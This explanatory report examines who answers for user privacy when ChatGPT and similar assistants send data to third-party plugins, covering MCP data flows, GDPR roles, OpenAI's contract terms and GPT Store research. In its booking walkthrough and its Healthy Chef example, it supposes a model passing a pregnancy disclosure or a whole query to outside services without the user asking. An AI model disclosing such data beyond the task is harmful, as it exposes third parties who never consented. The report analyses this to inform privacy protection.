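# Who answers for user privacy when AI apps use third-party plugins

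## How user data reaches a plugin and what it means to answer for it

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can use software that other companies run. When a user asks for a restaurant table, for example, ChatGPT may send some information about the request to a booking company's server and use the reply in its answer. Such software has had several names, of which "plugin" is the most general. The company that runs the chatbot is the platform, and whoever builds and runs the plugin is the developer.

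ChatGPT had more than 800 million users when OpenAI opened its plugin directory to outside developers in December 2025, according to VentureBeat. Most plugins connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed and OpenAI also uses. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software kits.

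Besides the user, the platform and the developer, the data involves two other groups. The first is the developer's suppliers. The privacy notice for the restaurant-booking service of Revolut, a financial technology company, lists cloud hosting, communications, analytics and customer support providers among those who may receive a diner's data. The second is people the user mentions in a conversation, such as friends coming to dinner, who may never have used the chatbot, the plugin or the booking service.

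### One booking, step by step

A hypothetical user has spent half an hour planning her sister's birthday with ChatGPT. She has typed that her sister is pregnant and has not told their parents, that money is short this month, and that four people will come. Now she asks for a quiet table nearby on Friday at seven. Her data would follow the route that the platforms document.

Some of the setup happens before the user makes a request. When she enables a booking plugin, she sees the developer's terms and privacy policy, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. If the plugin needs her account with the booking company, she signs in there and ChatGPT receives an access token, which lets it use the account without her password. (The booking company Resy doesn't require sign-in when a user connects its plugin to Claude.) ChatGPT also fetches a list of the plugin's tools from the developer's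 server. A tool is one operation, such as checking availability, and its entry in the list gives its name, the input fields it accepts, and usually a description.

Her request itself goes only to the platform. The model reads it along with the conversation so far and, if she has left the Memory feature on, things ChatGPT saved from earlier conversations. Then it selects a tool. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically based on the context and the user's prompts. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT uses installed plugins whenever they are relevant to a request, so she does not have to name the plugin.

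Next the model fills in the tool's fields, and most of the privacy question depends on what it enters. Resy's availability tool in Claude uses a restaurant, a date and a party size, which reveal little. A booking can involve more, and iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT can now book restaurant tables and join waitlists through Yelp* lists contact details and special requests among the things a user can set in the chat. If a booking tool has a free-text field for special requests, the model might enter "quiet table" or "quiet table, one guest is pregnant, no raw fish". Both are reasonable attempts to help, and the user typed neither, but the second gives the booking company information about her sister's health.

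The developer influences what data the plugin receives by deciding which fields exist. A field for party size accepts only a number, while a free-text field accepts whatever the model writes. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* bar developers from asking for whole chat transcripts or for broad fields "just in case", and tell them to work only with the snippets "the client or model chooses to send". "Client" here means the chat software, so the phrase does not mention the user.

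She may get to check the data before it is sent. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that chat software show users the inputs before sending them, to prevent "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". ChatGPT's settings range from asking every time to allowing all actions, and one setting in between allows read actions without asking. That setting can still let user data reach a developer, because OpenAI tells developers to label a tool read-only if it retrieves information without changing anything. An availability search qualifies, even though it sends the search terms to the developer. Because the developer also supplies the label, the MCP specification requires chat software to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

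The AI app sends the plugin a short structured message with the tool's name, the filled-in fields and, from ChatGPT, extra data that neither the user nor the model wrote. OpenAI's *Reference* for developers lists this data as language, a hint about the device, a coarse location, an anonymised user id and an anonymised conversation id. OpenAI added the conversation id in January 2026 so that developers could connect several calls from one chat. It describes the location as city or region level. A sample message in the OpenAI forum post *_meta field now missing from tools/call POST request from openai* shows a latitude and longitude to nine and ten decimal places, but the developer who posted it had replaced the city with a placeholder and may have altered the digits too, so the sample is poor evidence of how precisely ChatGPT locates anyone. Anonymised ids can still become identifying, because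 once a user gives her name and phone number to book a table, the developer can attach both to the id that came with her searches.

OpenAI's *Plugins*, the full developer documentation, assigns the lasting business records to the developer's side. For a restaurant plugin, that means the booking. Once the booking reaches the developer's server, the developer's hosting company stores it and the restaurant receives it.

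The plugin then returns its main result to both the model and the on-screen panel, and the developer can add data that only the panel receives. The platform now holds data that came from the developer. ChatGPT may save relevant pieces to Memory and use them when it searches the web, and on consumer plans OpenAI may train models on them if the user has left "Improve the model for everyone" on. In December 2025, VentureBeat still listed whether OpenAI trains on this data among the questions the company had not answered.

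| Once this has happened | Platform holds | Developer holds | Others hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types her request | The whole conversation and any saved memories | A link to her account, if she signed in | Nothing |
| The model fills in the fields | The same, plus the text of the fields | No more than before | Nothing |
| ChatGPT sends the call | The same | The text of the fields, coarse location, language, device hint, user and conversation ids | The hosting company: a copy, on the developer's behalf |
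| The booking goes through | The same, plus the result | The booking, with name, contact details and special requests | The restaurant: the booking details |

The model does not write the fields in every design. OpenAI has been testing a Reserve button for its own restaurant listings with selected partners. Under OpenAI's *Restaurant reservation conversion spec*, pressing the button calls a tool named `restaurant_reservation`, and the only field ChatGPT always sends is the restaurant's id. The booking company's panel then opens inside the chat, and the diner can enter whatever details she chooses. The panel can send those details through ChatGPT as another tool call or straight to a web address that the developer has declared. OpenAI recommends that partners later add a `make_reservation` tool so that diners can complete the whole booking in the chat. How much the model discloses therefore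 depends on design choices that the platform and the developer make in advance.

### Plugins, Actions, apps, plugins

The term "plugin" has gone out of use and come back. OpenAI launched "ChatGPT plugins" in 2023, and OpenTable's *NEW*, an announcement from that year, describes one that recommended restaurants and linked to OpenTable's site for booking. Cut The SaaS's *ChatGPT Plugins* recounts that OpenAI retired these plugins in 2024 in favour of custom GPTs and Actions. Custom GPTs were versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose, and Actions let these GPTs call outside servers. The GPT Store, where users could find custom GPTs, opened in early 2024.

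"Apps" followed in October 2025, with seven pilot partners including Booking.com and Expedia, and OpenAI began taking submissions from any verified developer that December. An older edition of OpenAI's developer guidelines used "app" in sentences where the current edition uses "plugin". On 9 July 2026, OpenAI moved its app directory into a new Plugin Directory, according to Composio's *10 Best ChatGPT Plugins I'm Using in 2026*. OpenAI now uses "app" for the connection to an outside service and "plugin" for a package that can contain apps, written instructions for the model (called "skills"), or both. A plugin that contains only skills doesn't connect to an outside service.

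In 2023, the OpenTable plugin gave diners a link, and they entered their details on OpenTable's site. Android Authority's *ChatGPT can now help secure your spot at a restaurant* (2026) reported that by August 2026, ChatGPT users could book through Yelp, Resy or OpenTable without leaving the conversation. Resy describes diners entering their details and confirming the table inside ChatGPT. This makes the platform part of a transaction that it previously only linked to.

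### Controller, joint controller, processor

The main European data-protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", so it protects the pregnant sister as much as the user who typed about her. Under Article 3, it also applies to companies outside the Union that offer goods or services to people in the Union, whether or not those people pay.

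A controller is whoever "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means of the processing". The purposes are why someone uses the data, and the means are how. Controllers carry the main duties. Bird & Bird's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on controllers and processors* explains that Article 26 makes two or more controllers joint controllers if they determine purposes and means together. A processor handles personal data only on a controller's behalf and on its instructions. *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation by the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that processors may decide day-to-day matters such as which hardware to use, but a controller must decide what types of data to collect. It adds that joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility, though they must agree who does what.

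One company can hold two of these roles for the same diner. OpenTable describes itself as the controller of the data in its own websites, apps and booking flows, and as a processor for the guestbook that a restaurant keeps on OpenTable's software. A diner's name may be stored in both places, under different rules.

Whether a party is a controller or a processor depends on what it actually decides, so a contract alone cannot settle the question. This test is set out in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. JD Supra, a legal publisher, stresses in its summary that each operation must be analysed separately. The ICO likewise says a role is "not necessarily determined by a contract" and follows from who has "genuine, real-life influence and control".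 If a contract could settle the question, a company could collect whatever data it wanted, call itself a processor and avoid a controller's duties.

Under this test, the booking company in the birthday dinner example is a controller of its records on almost any reading, because it chose its input fields and decides how long to keep the booking. Its hosting company looks like a processor. OpenAI decided that ChatGPT would attach a location and two ids to each call, and built the system that turns a conversation into field text, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI had no role in sending the data. It is less clear whether OpenAI and the developer are joint controllers for that one operation. European courts have been widening the idea of joint control for years. The user is probably not a controller, since the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity.

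### Four senses of answering, and four questions

"Who answers for the data?" can mean at least four things, and the same party need not be the answer to all of them.

Answering for user privacy can mean having made a promise by contract. OpenAI requires developers to follow their own published privacy policies and may remove a plugin that breaks OpenAI's rules. Such promises are owed only to the other parties to the contract, and the sister was not one of them.

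It can ask who has a duty under law. A controller's duties under the GDPR exist whatever the contract provides, and they cover her.

"Who answers for user privacy" can mean who pays. A company that breaches a legal duty may pay nothing if no regulator fines it and nobody brings a claim. A company can also pay to settle a claim without admitting that it owed anything.

Answering for user data can also mean being able to stop its flow. The user can disconnect a plugin and OpenAI can drop it from the directory, but neither step deletes what the developer's server already holds. OpenAI describes a similar limit in its help page on plugins. Its support staff cannot reverse a transaction made through the plugin of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and disconnecting the plugin does not cancel a trade already submitted.

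The same four questions help show where each kind of responsibility fell in any real case. The first is who decided that the data would flow. In the dinner example, the user partly decided by installing the plugin and asking for a table, but the developer defined the fields, the platform set the defaults and its model generated the text. The second is who told the user. A link to a privacy policy at installation gives her some notice, but she can't learn from it what the model will write in a text field three weeks later. The third is who checked the plugin, either before it reached the directory or once it was running. The fourth is who bore the consequences when something went wrong. That might be a company that paid a fine, a developer that lost its access, or someone like the sister, whose news got out through a conversation she was not in.

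## ChatGPT's terms and what developers, users and OpenAI each promise

No single contract binds everyone involved in the birthday dinner, and the sister has not accepted any terms. The booking company accepts OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* when it creates its app, and those terms incorporate the plugin guidelines. The user accepts ChatGPT's terms of use, which incorporate OpenAI's *Service terms*. These add rules for particular features, including apps.

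The developer terms date from 17 December 2025 and the Service Terms from 13 November 2026. Both use "app" where the guidelines now use "plugin", and OpenAI's list of legal documents, *Terms & policies*, had no separate plugin terms in November 2026. The name change matters little for a booking plugin, because the developer terms cover any app that connects ChatGPT to a developer's server, including through MCP. The developer terms also forbid developers to facilitate cryptocurrency transfers or investment transactions, yet OpenAI supports trading through the Coinbase plugin, which suggests that some partners have negotiated different terms.

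### What the developer promises

In the contract, a message from ChatGPT to the booking company's server is an "App Request". The developer may collect, store and use it only as necessary to respond to it, follow its instructions or comply with the law. OpenAI makes no exception for other uses, even if the user agrees to them, so this is the strictest privacy promise in the contract.

The other promises depend more on what the developer publishes. OpenAI requires the developer to have a privacy policy that covers at least the categories of personal data it collects, its purposes, the categories of recipients, how long it keeps the data, and any controls it offers users. The booking company might write that it collects names, phone numbers and special requests to arrange reservations, passes them to restaurants and hosting providers, keeps them for two years, and lets diners delete them sooner.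 It doesn't have to name the recipients, so "analytics providers" could mean a dozen companies. Under the contract, the developer must also show users a legally adequate privacy notice before it processes their data.

Developers must also practise data minimisation, collecting no more than a task needs. A tool may include a short field for what the user is trying to do, but only if the field meaningfully improves the result. OpenAI forbids developers to request whole transcripts or earlier turns of the conversation, or to reconstruct the full chat from what they receive, although the conversation id that comes with each call would make reconstruction easier.

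Some data is off limits altogether: payment card data, protected health information, government identifiers such as social security numbers, and passwords and other credentials. OpenAI takes its definition of "protected health information" from HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, which mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them. So a note telling a restaurant that a guest is pregnant would normally fall outside the definition.

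The note would count as sensitive data instead, because the GDPR specially protects health information. OpenAI lets plugins collect such data only if the plugin's function strictly requires it, the user has given legally adequate consent, and the developer prominently discloses the collection and use at or before the point of collection. A free-text box for special requests makes these conditions hard to meet, because the developer doesn't know in advance what the model will write. The consent condition also refers only to the user, but the pregnant guest is the user's sister, and one adult can't normally consent to the use of another's health data.

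If the booking company discovers a vulnerability or breach involving its server or the requests it has received, it must promptly give OpenAI the details. The contract sets no specific deadline and doesn't require the company to tell users. The law may require more. The GDPR generally gives a controller 72 hours to notify its regulator, and requires it to tell the people affected when the risk to them is high. The company is also liable to OpenAI if a subcontractor, such as its hosting provider, fails to comply with the terms.

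The developer must also indemnify OpenAI, which means covering OpenAI's losses and legal costs when a third party brings a claim relating to the plugin. The indemnity has no cap and no exception for claims that OpenAI partly caused. Suppose the model writes the pregnancy into the special-requests box, a restaurant employee mentions it to the parents, and the sister sues OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that her claim relates to the plugin and ask the booking company to pay, even though the company never asked for the information. The argument might fail, because California law governs the contract and courts there tend to read general indemnities narrowly when the party seeking payment was itself at fault. Even if it succeeds, a two-person company may not be able to pay much.

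### What the user agrees to

A user who enables an app agrees to "authorize and instruct" OpenAI to send the app her data. In the Service Terms, OpenAI defines that data as the applicable portions of her content, which includes her messages and ChatGPT's answers, plus "certain information such as your country and state".

OpenAI's help pages describe much more data leaving ChatGPT than the contract does, so a user who read only the contract would expect less sharing. For example, OpenAI explains that when a user asks the design app Canva for a business flyer, the app may draw on a saved memory of her dog-walking business. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* also lists IP address, time zone, approximate latitude and longitude, and a postal code derived from the IP address.

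The word "instruct" matters because, in data-protection law, a controller instructs a processor. If the transfer happens on the user's instruction, OpenAI appears to be merely passing the data along. But she asked for a quiet table, and she may never see the text that the model writes. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT automatically approves actions it considers low-risk unless another setting or policy overrides this. OpenAI lists sharing sensitive health information as an example of an action that may need additional review, so a note about the pregnancy could trigger an approval card. If it doesn't, her "instruction" is just her earlier agreement to let ChatGPT choose what to send.

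She also agrees to use apps at her own risk and to be solely responsible for the actions she takes with them. OpenAI tells her, in capital letters, not to enable an app unless she knows and trusts the service behind it and has reviewed its terms and privacy policy. ChatGPT shows her both documents first, but this helps little if she doesn't read or understand them, and each new plugin adds two more. Birhane (2026), in an analysis of six generative AI services' terms from an EU consumer's perspective, cites established research that people do not understand terms of use well.

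The user also warrants that she has all the rights and permissions needed for what she types, including what she types about other people. This warranty appears in both OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, and its *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply to residents of the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK. If her sister had told her about the pregnancy in confidence, the user may have broken this warranty before any plugin received the news.

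### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI promises developers that it will take reasonable and appropriate measures to keep its own services secure. It reserves the right to review, test or remove an app at any time, but accepts no obligation to monitor apps or their content. The same applies to users under the Service Terms, so a user can't claim breach of contract merely because OpenAI never checked a plugin.

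Once a developer has the data, OpenAI accepts no responsibility for it unless OpenAI owns the application. This disclaimer applies only after the handover and doesn't mention the choice of what to send. Under the developer terms, however, OpenAI also isn't responsible to the developer for the content of the requests OpenAI sends. Although OpenAI's model wrote the pregnancy note, the booking company has agreed that OpenAI isn't responsible for its content, and the user has agreed that OpenAI isn't responsible for what happens to it after delivery.

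The user could still complain that ChatGPT should never have sent the note, but outside Europe she would have trouble finding a contractual promise that OpenAI broke. OpenAI states in its help pages that apps receive "relevant" conversation content. However, a help page is weaker than a contract term, and OpenAI excludes even its privacy policy from the terms of use. European users have a stronger basis for a complaint because OpenAI promises to provide its services to them with reasonable skill and care.

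OpenAI's terms limit its liability to developers and users differently. The developer terms cap what OpenAI owes developers under those terms at $100. If OpenAI wrongly removed the booking plugin and the company lost a season's reservations, the company could recover at most $100 under the contract, so far as the law allows such a limit. That cap does not apply to users' claims. Users outside Europe have accepted a separate cap of $100 or what they paid for the service in the preceding 12 months, whichever is greater, so a subscriber who had paid $240 could recover up to $240.

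| Who has a claim against OpenAI | Cap in the terms | Where the claim goes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100 in total | Individual arbitration, with some exceptions |
| Consumer outside Europe | The greater of $100 and 12 months' payments | Individual arbitration or small claims court, unless the user opted out of arbitration in time |
| Consumer in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK | No fixed sum | Local courts |
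| Someone mentioned in a chat who has no contract with OpenAI | None | Courts, under general law |

The European terms do have the same $100-or-12-months cap for people who use ChatGPT for business. For consumers, OpenAI excludes liability for some losses, such as those from events beyond its reasonable control, but leaves their statutory rights intact. The Service Terms are also part of the European contract, so European consumers agree to use apps at their own risk, though that agreement can't take away their legal rights.

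### Reviewed, but "not verified"

OpenAI's Service Terms describe third-party apps as "not developed or verified by OpenAI", but its instructions to developers describe quite a lot of checking. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires a developer whose plugin connects to a server to prove its identity, link to a privacy policy and attest that it complies with OpenAI's policies. The developer must also supply a test account, a video, five test cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should decline or ask for clarification. After publication, OpenAI scans the server daily. When submissions opened in December 2025, OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* described the apps eligible for publication as those that "meet our quality and safety standards".

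OpenAI also gives an "OpenAI Verified" badge to plugins from selected developers after reviewing them for quality, reliability and usefulness. It warns organisations that the badge doesn't replace their own privacy or security review. The badge contradicts, in the ordinary sense of the word "verified", the contract under which users install these plugins, which describes third-party apps as not verified by OpenAI.

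A lawyer for OpenAI could reconcile the two by reading "not verified" as a refusal to guarantee the result of any check. That reading is reasonable, but for privacy the Service Terms are probably more accurate. Reviewers can see the fields a tool asks for and the data it returns. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a common reason for rejection is that a plugin returns types of user data that its privacy policy doesn't disclose. This privacy check concerns data coming back to ChatGPT, but most of the risk to the diner comes from what the booking company does with the data it keeps.

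OpenAI stores a copy of each tool's definition but not the server's code. If a developer adds a field called "conversation summary" to the definition, the next scan should find the change, and OpenAI keeps the old definition live until the new one passes automated checks. But the scan can't detect a developer copying its bookings database to an advertising company, because that doesn't change the definition. Developers don't need approval for server changes that leave the published definition intact.

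A user who relied on the badge might still have an argument under consumer-protection law, which generally covers the overall impression a company gives as well as its small print. The argument would be stronger if the plugin didn't work than if it misused data, because OpenAI describes the badge in terms of quality, reliability and usefulness.

### Clause 2.3: separate and independent

OpenAI tries to settle the legal roles in clause 2.3 of the developer terms. OpenAI and the developer agree that they are "separate and independent controllers or processors" of personal data with respect to their own users or customers. They also agree that neither handles personal data on the other's behalf or acts as the other's "service provider", which is roughly California's term for a processor.

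The words "or processors" probably reflect that OpenAI's role varies with the customer. Businesses that buy ChatGPT have OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, the kind of contract a controller signs with its processor, so an employer may be the controller of its staff's conversations. When someone plans a family dinner on a personal account, no business customer is involved, and OpenAI is itself a controller.

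OpenAI revised this clause in January 2024. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI specifies further plugin exports rules*, a note for a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, concluded that the revision ended OpenAI's role as a separate controller. That seems too strong for the current wording, under which OpenAI can be either a controller or a processor. Bai also reports that the revision introduced the developer's duty to show users a privacy notice before processing their data.

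If the clause describes the facts correctly, the booking company needs its own legal basis for using the diner's data and must handle her requests for access or deletion itself. OpenAI would not have to supervise the booking company the way a controller must supervise a processor. To have everything erased, the diner would have to ask both companies. The booking company would be responsible for failures on its own server.

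Even then, OpenAI would remain responsible for sending the data. Disclosing personal data to another company counts as processing under the GDPR, so OpenAI would need a legal basis for it and could send no more than the purpose required. The user's authorisation doesn't obviously remove those duties. The exemption for household activity covers the user, but according to a recital, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for such activity.

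A regulator could also decide that the clause does not match the facts. This is most likely for the step in which ChatGPT fills in the fields and sends them, because both companies shape that step and benefit from the booking. The regulator could find joint control of that step alone and leave the developer solely responsible for later uses. European courts have divided responsibility by operation before. The two companies would then have to agree who does what and make the essence of that agreement available to users, and each would have to answer users' requests about that step.

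The contract contains some evidence that the developer isn't fully independent of OpenAI. OpenAI lets the developer use the data only to answer the request, which looks a little like a controller's instruction to a processor. This evidence isn't conclusive, because independent companies often share data on condition that the recipient uses it for only one purpose, and the booking company still decides how to run its reservations business.

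### Who is in a position to protect the data

The best argument for making the developer responsible is that only the booking company knows which employees can read special requests, which analytics company receives a copy, and whether old bookings survive in a backup after a diner deletes her account. OpenAI can't see or change any of this from the tool definition. It could demand audits, but auditing every plugin would be expensive, and a platform liable for every developer's failures would probably admit only large companies. Many diners also have an account with the booking company already, and wouldn't expect OpenAI to answer for how the company stores their reservations.

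The opposing argument is that OpenAI designs the flow and the consent screen. It decides how much of the conversation and Memory the model can use to fill in a field, which extra data to attach, and which actions need approval. It could also require users to approve the exact text before every transfer, which would be tiresome for a restaurant search but less so for a message about somebody's health. The booking company controls none of this. It could replace the free-text box with a menu of common requests, and it can delete the pregnancy note once it arrives, but it can't stop the model from writing the note in a box that accepts text.

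OpenAI already uses its position to control location data. It tells developers not to ask for a city or coordinates in a tool's fields and to rely instead on the location that ChatGPT supplies. OpenAI says this lets "appropriate policy and consent controls" apply and keeps the handling of location "auditable and revocable". The same reasoning would support checking free text for health information, though that is harder to recognise than coordinates.

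These arguments concern different stages of data handling, and both seem largely right. Making the developer answer for storage and later use is sensible. It is much harder to justify OpenAI disclaiming responsibility to developers for the content of requests, because OpenAI's model writes that content and the developer can influence it only through the fields it offers.

### A booking plugin that keeps messages for advertising

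Suppose the booking company keeps the text of every request, links it to the diner's phone number, and uses it to target ads to her on other websites. After the birthday dinner, she starts seeing ads for prams. Whether the company has broken OpenAI's rules depends partly on its privacy policy.

| OpenAI's rule | If the policy omits advertising | If the policy discloses advertising |
|---|---|---|
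| Use requests only as necessary to respond, follow instructions or comply with law (contract, 1.2) | Broken | Broken |
| Process data only as the user authorised and under a notice shown beforehand (contract, 2.3) | Broken | Depends on whether the user really authorised it |
| State purposes and recipients in the policy, and follow it (guidelines) | Broken | Kept, if the policy is complete and accurate |
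| Profile users only with explicit disclosure, narrow scope and meaningful user control (guidelines) | Broken | Depends on the scope and the controls |
| Collect sensitive data only if strictly necessary, with consent and prominent disclosure (guidelines) | Broken for the pregnancy note | Almost certainly broken for the pregnancy note |
| Do not serve advertisements in the plugin (guidelines) | Kept, because the advertisements appear elsewhere | Kept, for the same reason |

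The ban on advertisements is little help because it covers only what the plugin shows. Clause 1.2 matters most, because choosing an advertisement three weeks later isn't necessary to book a table, and disclosing the practice doesn't make it necessary.

OpenAI's rules can be read together, although a developer could argue that they are inconsistent. Clause 2.3 refers to "disclosed purposes", and the guidelines permit some profiling if the developer discloses it and gives users control, so the developer could say that disclosure must have some effect. The terms also incorporate the guidelines without stating which prevails in a conflict. But the guidelines' allowance for profiling could cover a plugin that tracks repeated searches to prevent fraud, for instance, if that were necessary to handle requests safely. Advertising on other websites is much further from the request, so the developer's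 argument looks weak. If the tool had also requested earlier messages from the model to improve its advertising profiles, it would have broken the ban on requesting chat history, even if its policy had disclosed the practice.

OpenAI can enforce all of these rules. It can remove the plugin at any time for any reason and terminate the contract immediately for a material breach. It can also bring a claim in arbitration or, in some circumstances, ask a court for an order to stop the abuse. If users sue OpenAI over the advertisements, it can invoke the developer's indemnity, which would reimburse OpenAI but pay the users nothing directly.

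OpenAI would first have to find out. Its test cases would show that the plugin books tables correctly, and its daily scan would show that the plugin's definition hasn't changed. OpenAI is more likely to find out from a complaint, as it reviews user reports and may investigate the plugin and its server. But the diner who sees the pram advertisements can't easily connect them to a restaurant booking.

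The limits in clause 1.2 still apply after the contract ends, so even after removal the developer would have no right to use the stored messages for advertising. But the contract doesn't specifically require the developer to delete old requests when it ends, and it gives OpenAI no right to inspect the developer's databases. OpenAI would have to rely on the general limit on storage and on the developer's word that the messages were gone.

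A user can't readily enforce the developer terms, because she isn't a party to them. California law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract that the parties meant to benefit her, but these terms don't expressly give users that right, so a court would have to infer it. If she brought a claim against OpenAI, she would face its disclaimer of responsibility for data it has handed over and, outside Europe, its liability cap and arbitration clause.

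OpenAI warns that disconnecting the plugin doesn't automatically delete existing chats and memories, so she would have to remove those separately and ask the booking company to delete its own copy. If the GDPR applies, she can also demand to see what data the company holds and object to its use for direct marketing, which the company must then stop. She can complain to a data-protection regulator or sue the company for damages. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's breach of its own published privacy policy as a deceptive practice, but it chooses which cases to bring.

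Her sister has the same rights under the GDPR, but to use them she would first have to learn that a restaurant-booking company knew she was pregnant.

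## What plugins in the GPT Store collected and what their privacy policies said

Most of the evidence on how plugin developers treat user data comes from the GPT Store. Its custom GPTs connected to outside servers through Actions. Each Action came with a specification, which researchers could download, that listed its input fields and described them in ordinary language. Two research teams collected thousands of these specifications in 2024 and compared them with the developers' privacy policies.

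OpenAI warned users at the time that it "does not independently verify the API provider's privacy and security practices" (Wei and Xue, 2025, *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*). The API provider was whoever ran the server that an Action contacted. The GPT Store therefore shows how developers behave when a platform requires a privacy policy but leaves users to decide whom to trust.

### How researchers read thousands of Actions

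The builder of a custom GPT could write an Action for her own server or attach one that another company ran. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) covers about 119,000 GPTs and 4,592 Actions found in a May 2024 crawl. OpenAI offered no way to download the whole store, so the researchers gathered links from 13 sources, mostly unofficial indexes, and used them to fetch each GPT's description file from OpenAI. Only 4.6% of the GPTs contained an Action, so the findings about outside services concern roughly 5,500 GPTs.

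Developers described the same data in many ways. One location field was described as "city, state" and another, in French, as the name of a municipality. To make the fields comparable, three researchers sorted 1,000 descriptions by hand, starting from the data types that Google uses for Android apps. They added types for data that didn't fit and finished with 145 types in 24 categories. OpenAI's GPT-4o model labelled the remaining descriptions, using the five most similar hand-labelled examples for each. Human reviewers checked 2,013 of the model's labels and found about 92% correct.

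*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) started from a larger pool of 343,122 GPTs, taken from an April 2024 crawl and an existing dataset. Of these, 8,192 had Actions, and the researchers' software could consistently read the specifications of 5,286. Those specifications contained 44,102 parameters, or input fields.

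This team looked only for personal data, using 83 categories based on US guidance and the GDPR. They labelled 775 fields by hand and trained a small language model to label the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken labels, their model scored 0.87 and GPT-4o scored 0.61. Both teams relied on unofficial indexes of the same store, so their samples probably overlap, which makes agreement between their findings weaker confirmation than if they had studied separate populations.

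### What the Actions asked for

About half of the Actions that Wu and colleagues studied collected five or more types of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. The most common type was the search query, which Actions collected in 46.5% of the GPTs with Actions. Wei and Xue found almost the same proportion in their sample, where 738 of 1,568 GPTs with external services collected users' queries. A search tool needs the user's query, but collecting it becomes a privacy problem when the query contains more than the service needs.

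The builder of Healthy Chef, a GPT that suggested recipes and diet plans, included two Actions. One came from Spoonacular, which Wu and colleagues class as the builder's own service, and it received only the ingredients users had and their dietary preferences. The other came from Adzedek, an advertising service, and it received the user's entire query, including health information unrelated to finding a recipe. If the user in the birthday dinner example had asked what to cook for her pregnant sister, Adzedek would probably have been told about the pregnancy too.

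The builder attached the advertising Action, Adzedek asked for the whole query, and OpenAI's model sent it. OpenAI had also recently lifted its restrictions on advertising in custom GPTs.

The user had little chance of finding out, because OpenAI required a privacy policy for each Action but not for the GPT as a whole, and the GPT's interface did not list its Actions. She would have had to know that Adzedek was involved before she could look for its policy. Carrillo and colleagues add that users agreed to calls to outside services without first seeing the data ChatGPT would send.

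Wu and colleagues classed 82.9% of Actions in the GPT Store as third-party, meaning that the Action's web domain differed from that of the GPT's builder. This method may overcount, since a builder who ran her own Action from a rented domain would be counted as a third party. Third-party Actions collected only 6.03% more data on average than builders' own. The bigger concern is that two parties shared the developer's role, since the builder chose the Action but another company received the data and wrote the privacy policy.

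The same outside company could also appear in many GPTs. AdIntelli, another advertising Action, was in 3.5% of GPTs with Actions and collected the GPT's name, its description and keywords from the conversation. Wu and colleagues warn that AdIntelli could track users across GPTs, but did not observe this. Advertising looks rarer among MCP servers. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of it at 0.57% of 101,363 open addresses, though that population is far broader than ChatGPT's directory.

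Some Actions collected data that OpenAI had explicitly banned them from collecting. About 500 GPTs, or 9.1% of those with Actions, requested security credentials. Most of these requested API keys, which let one program use another's service. Only 0.7% of GPTs with Actions requested passwords.

Cax TaskPal, a task-management assistant, had a calendar Action that collected users' names and passwords. The GPT's output to the researchers gave OAuth as the reason, but OAuth normally lets users sign in without giving their password to another service. OpenAI had the same specifications as the researchers and could have searched them for the word "password".

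Carrillo and colleagues classed 15,392 of their 44,102 fields, or about 35%, as personal or sensitive. That category is broad, and about a third of the fields in it are for web addresses (2,568) or language (2,493). A language setting usually reveals little about a person, though a web address can reveal a lot if it leads to their profile. Far fewer fields were for email addresses (654), medical history (98) or phone numbers (93).

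The most worrying fields are probably the 5,083 that could take a user's whole prompt or conversation. They can contain any of the other kinds of data, so a count of medical fields understates how much medical information developers could receive. For example, a user's mention of a sister's pregnancy would be more likely to arrive in a field called "user_input" than in one called "medical_history".

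There is also evidence that blatant over-collection was uncommon. Wei and Xue compared the personal data that GPTs requested with the purposes in their instructions, and found only eight GPTs that collected personal information they didn't need, such as email addresses. Their test focused on a few kinds of identifying data and might miss a broad query field like Adzedek's, but it suggests that many Actions had an ordinary use for the data they requested. A CV-writing service, for example, needs a user's work history, though its developer should still tell the user what happens to it. There is much stronger evidence that developers failed to disclose their data practices adequately than that they collected too much.

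### Matching the fields to the policies

Wu and colleagues managed to download policies for 94% of the Actions. They split each policy into sentences and had a language model pick out the ones about data collection. The model then compared each type of data that the Action requested with each of those sentences, and gave the match one of five labels:

| Label | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Clear | The Action asks for the end time of a query, and the policy mentions a timestamp for the request |
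| Vague | The Action asks for a script to produce, and the policy mentions data that users post through online services |
| Omitted | The Action asks for an email address, and the policy mentions only a user name and mailing address |
| Ambiguous | The Action asks for a shopping category, and the policy both denies collecting personal data and describes using it |
| Incorrect | The Action asks for the user's level of fitness, and the policy denies collecting personal information |

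When sentences received different labels, the researchers kept the label most favourable to the developer. They counted clear and vague disclosures as consistent with the policy and the other three labels as inconsistent. By this standard, nearly half of the Actions disclosed more than half of the data they collected, but only 5.8% disclosed all of it.

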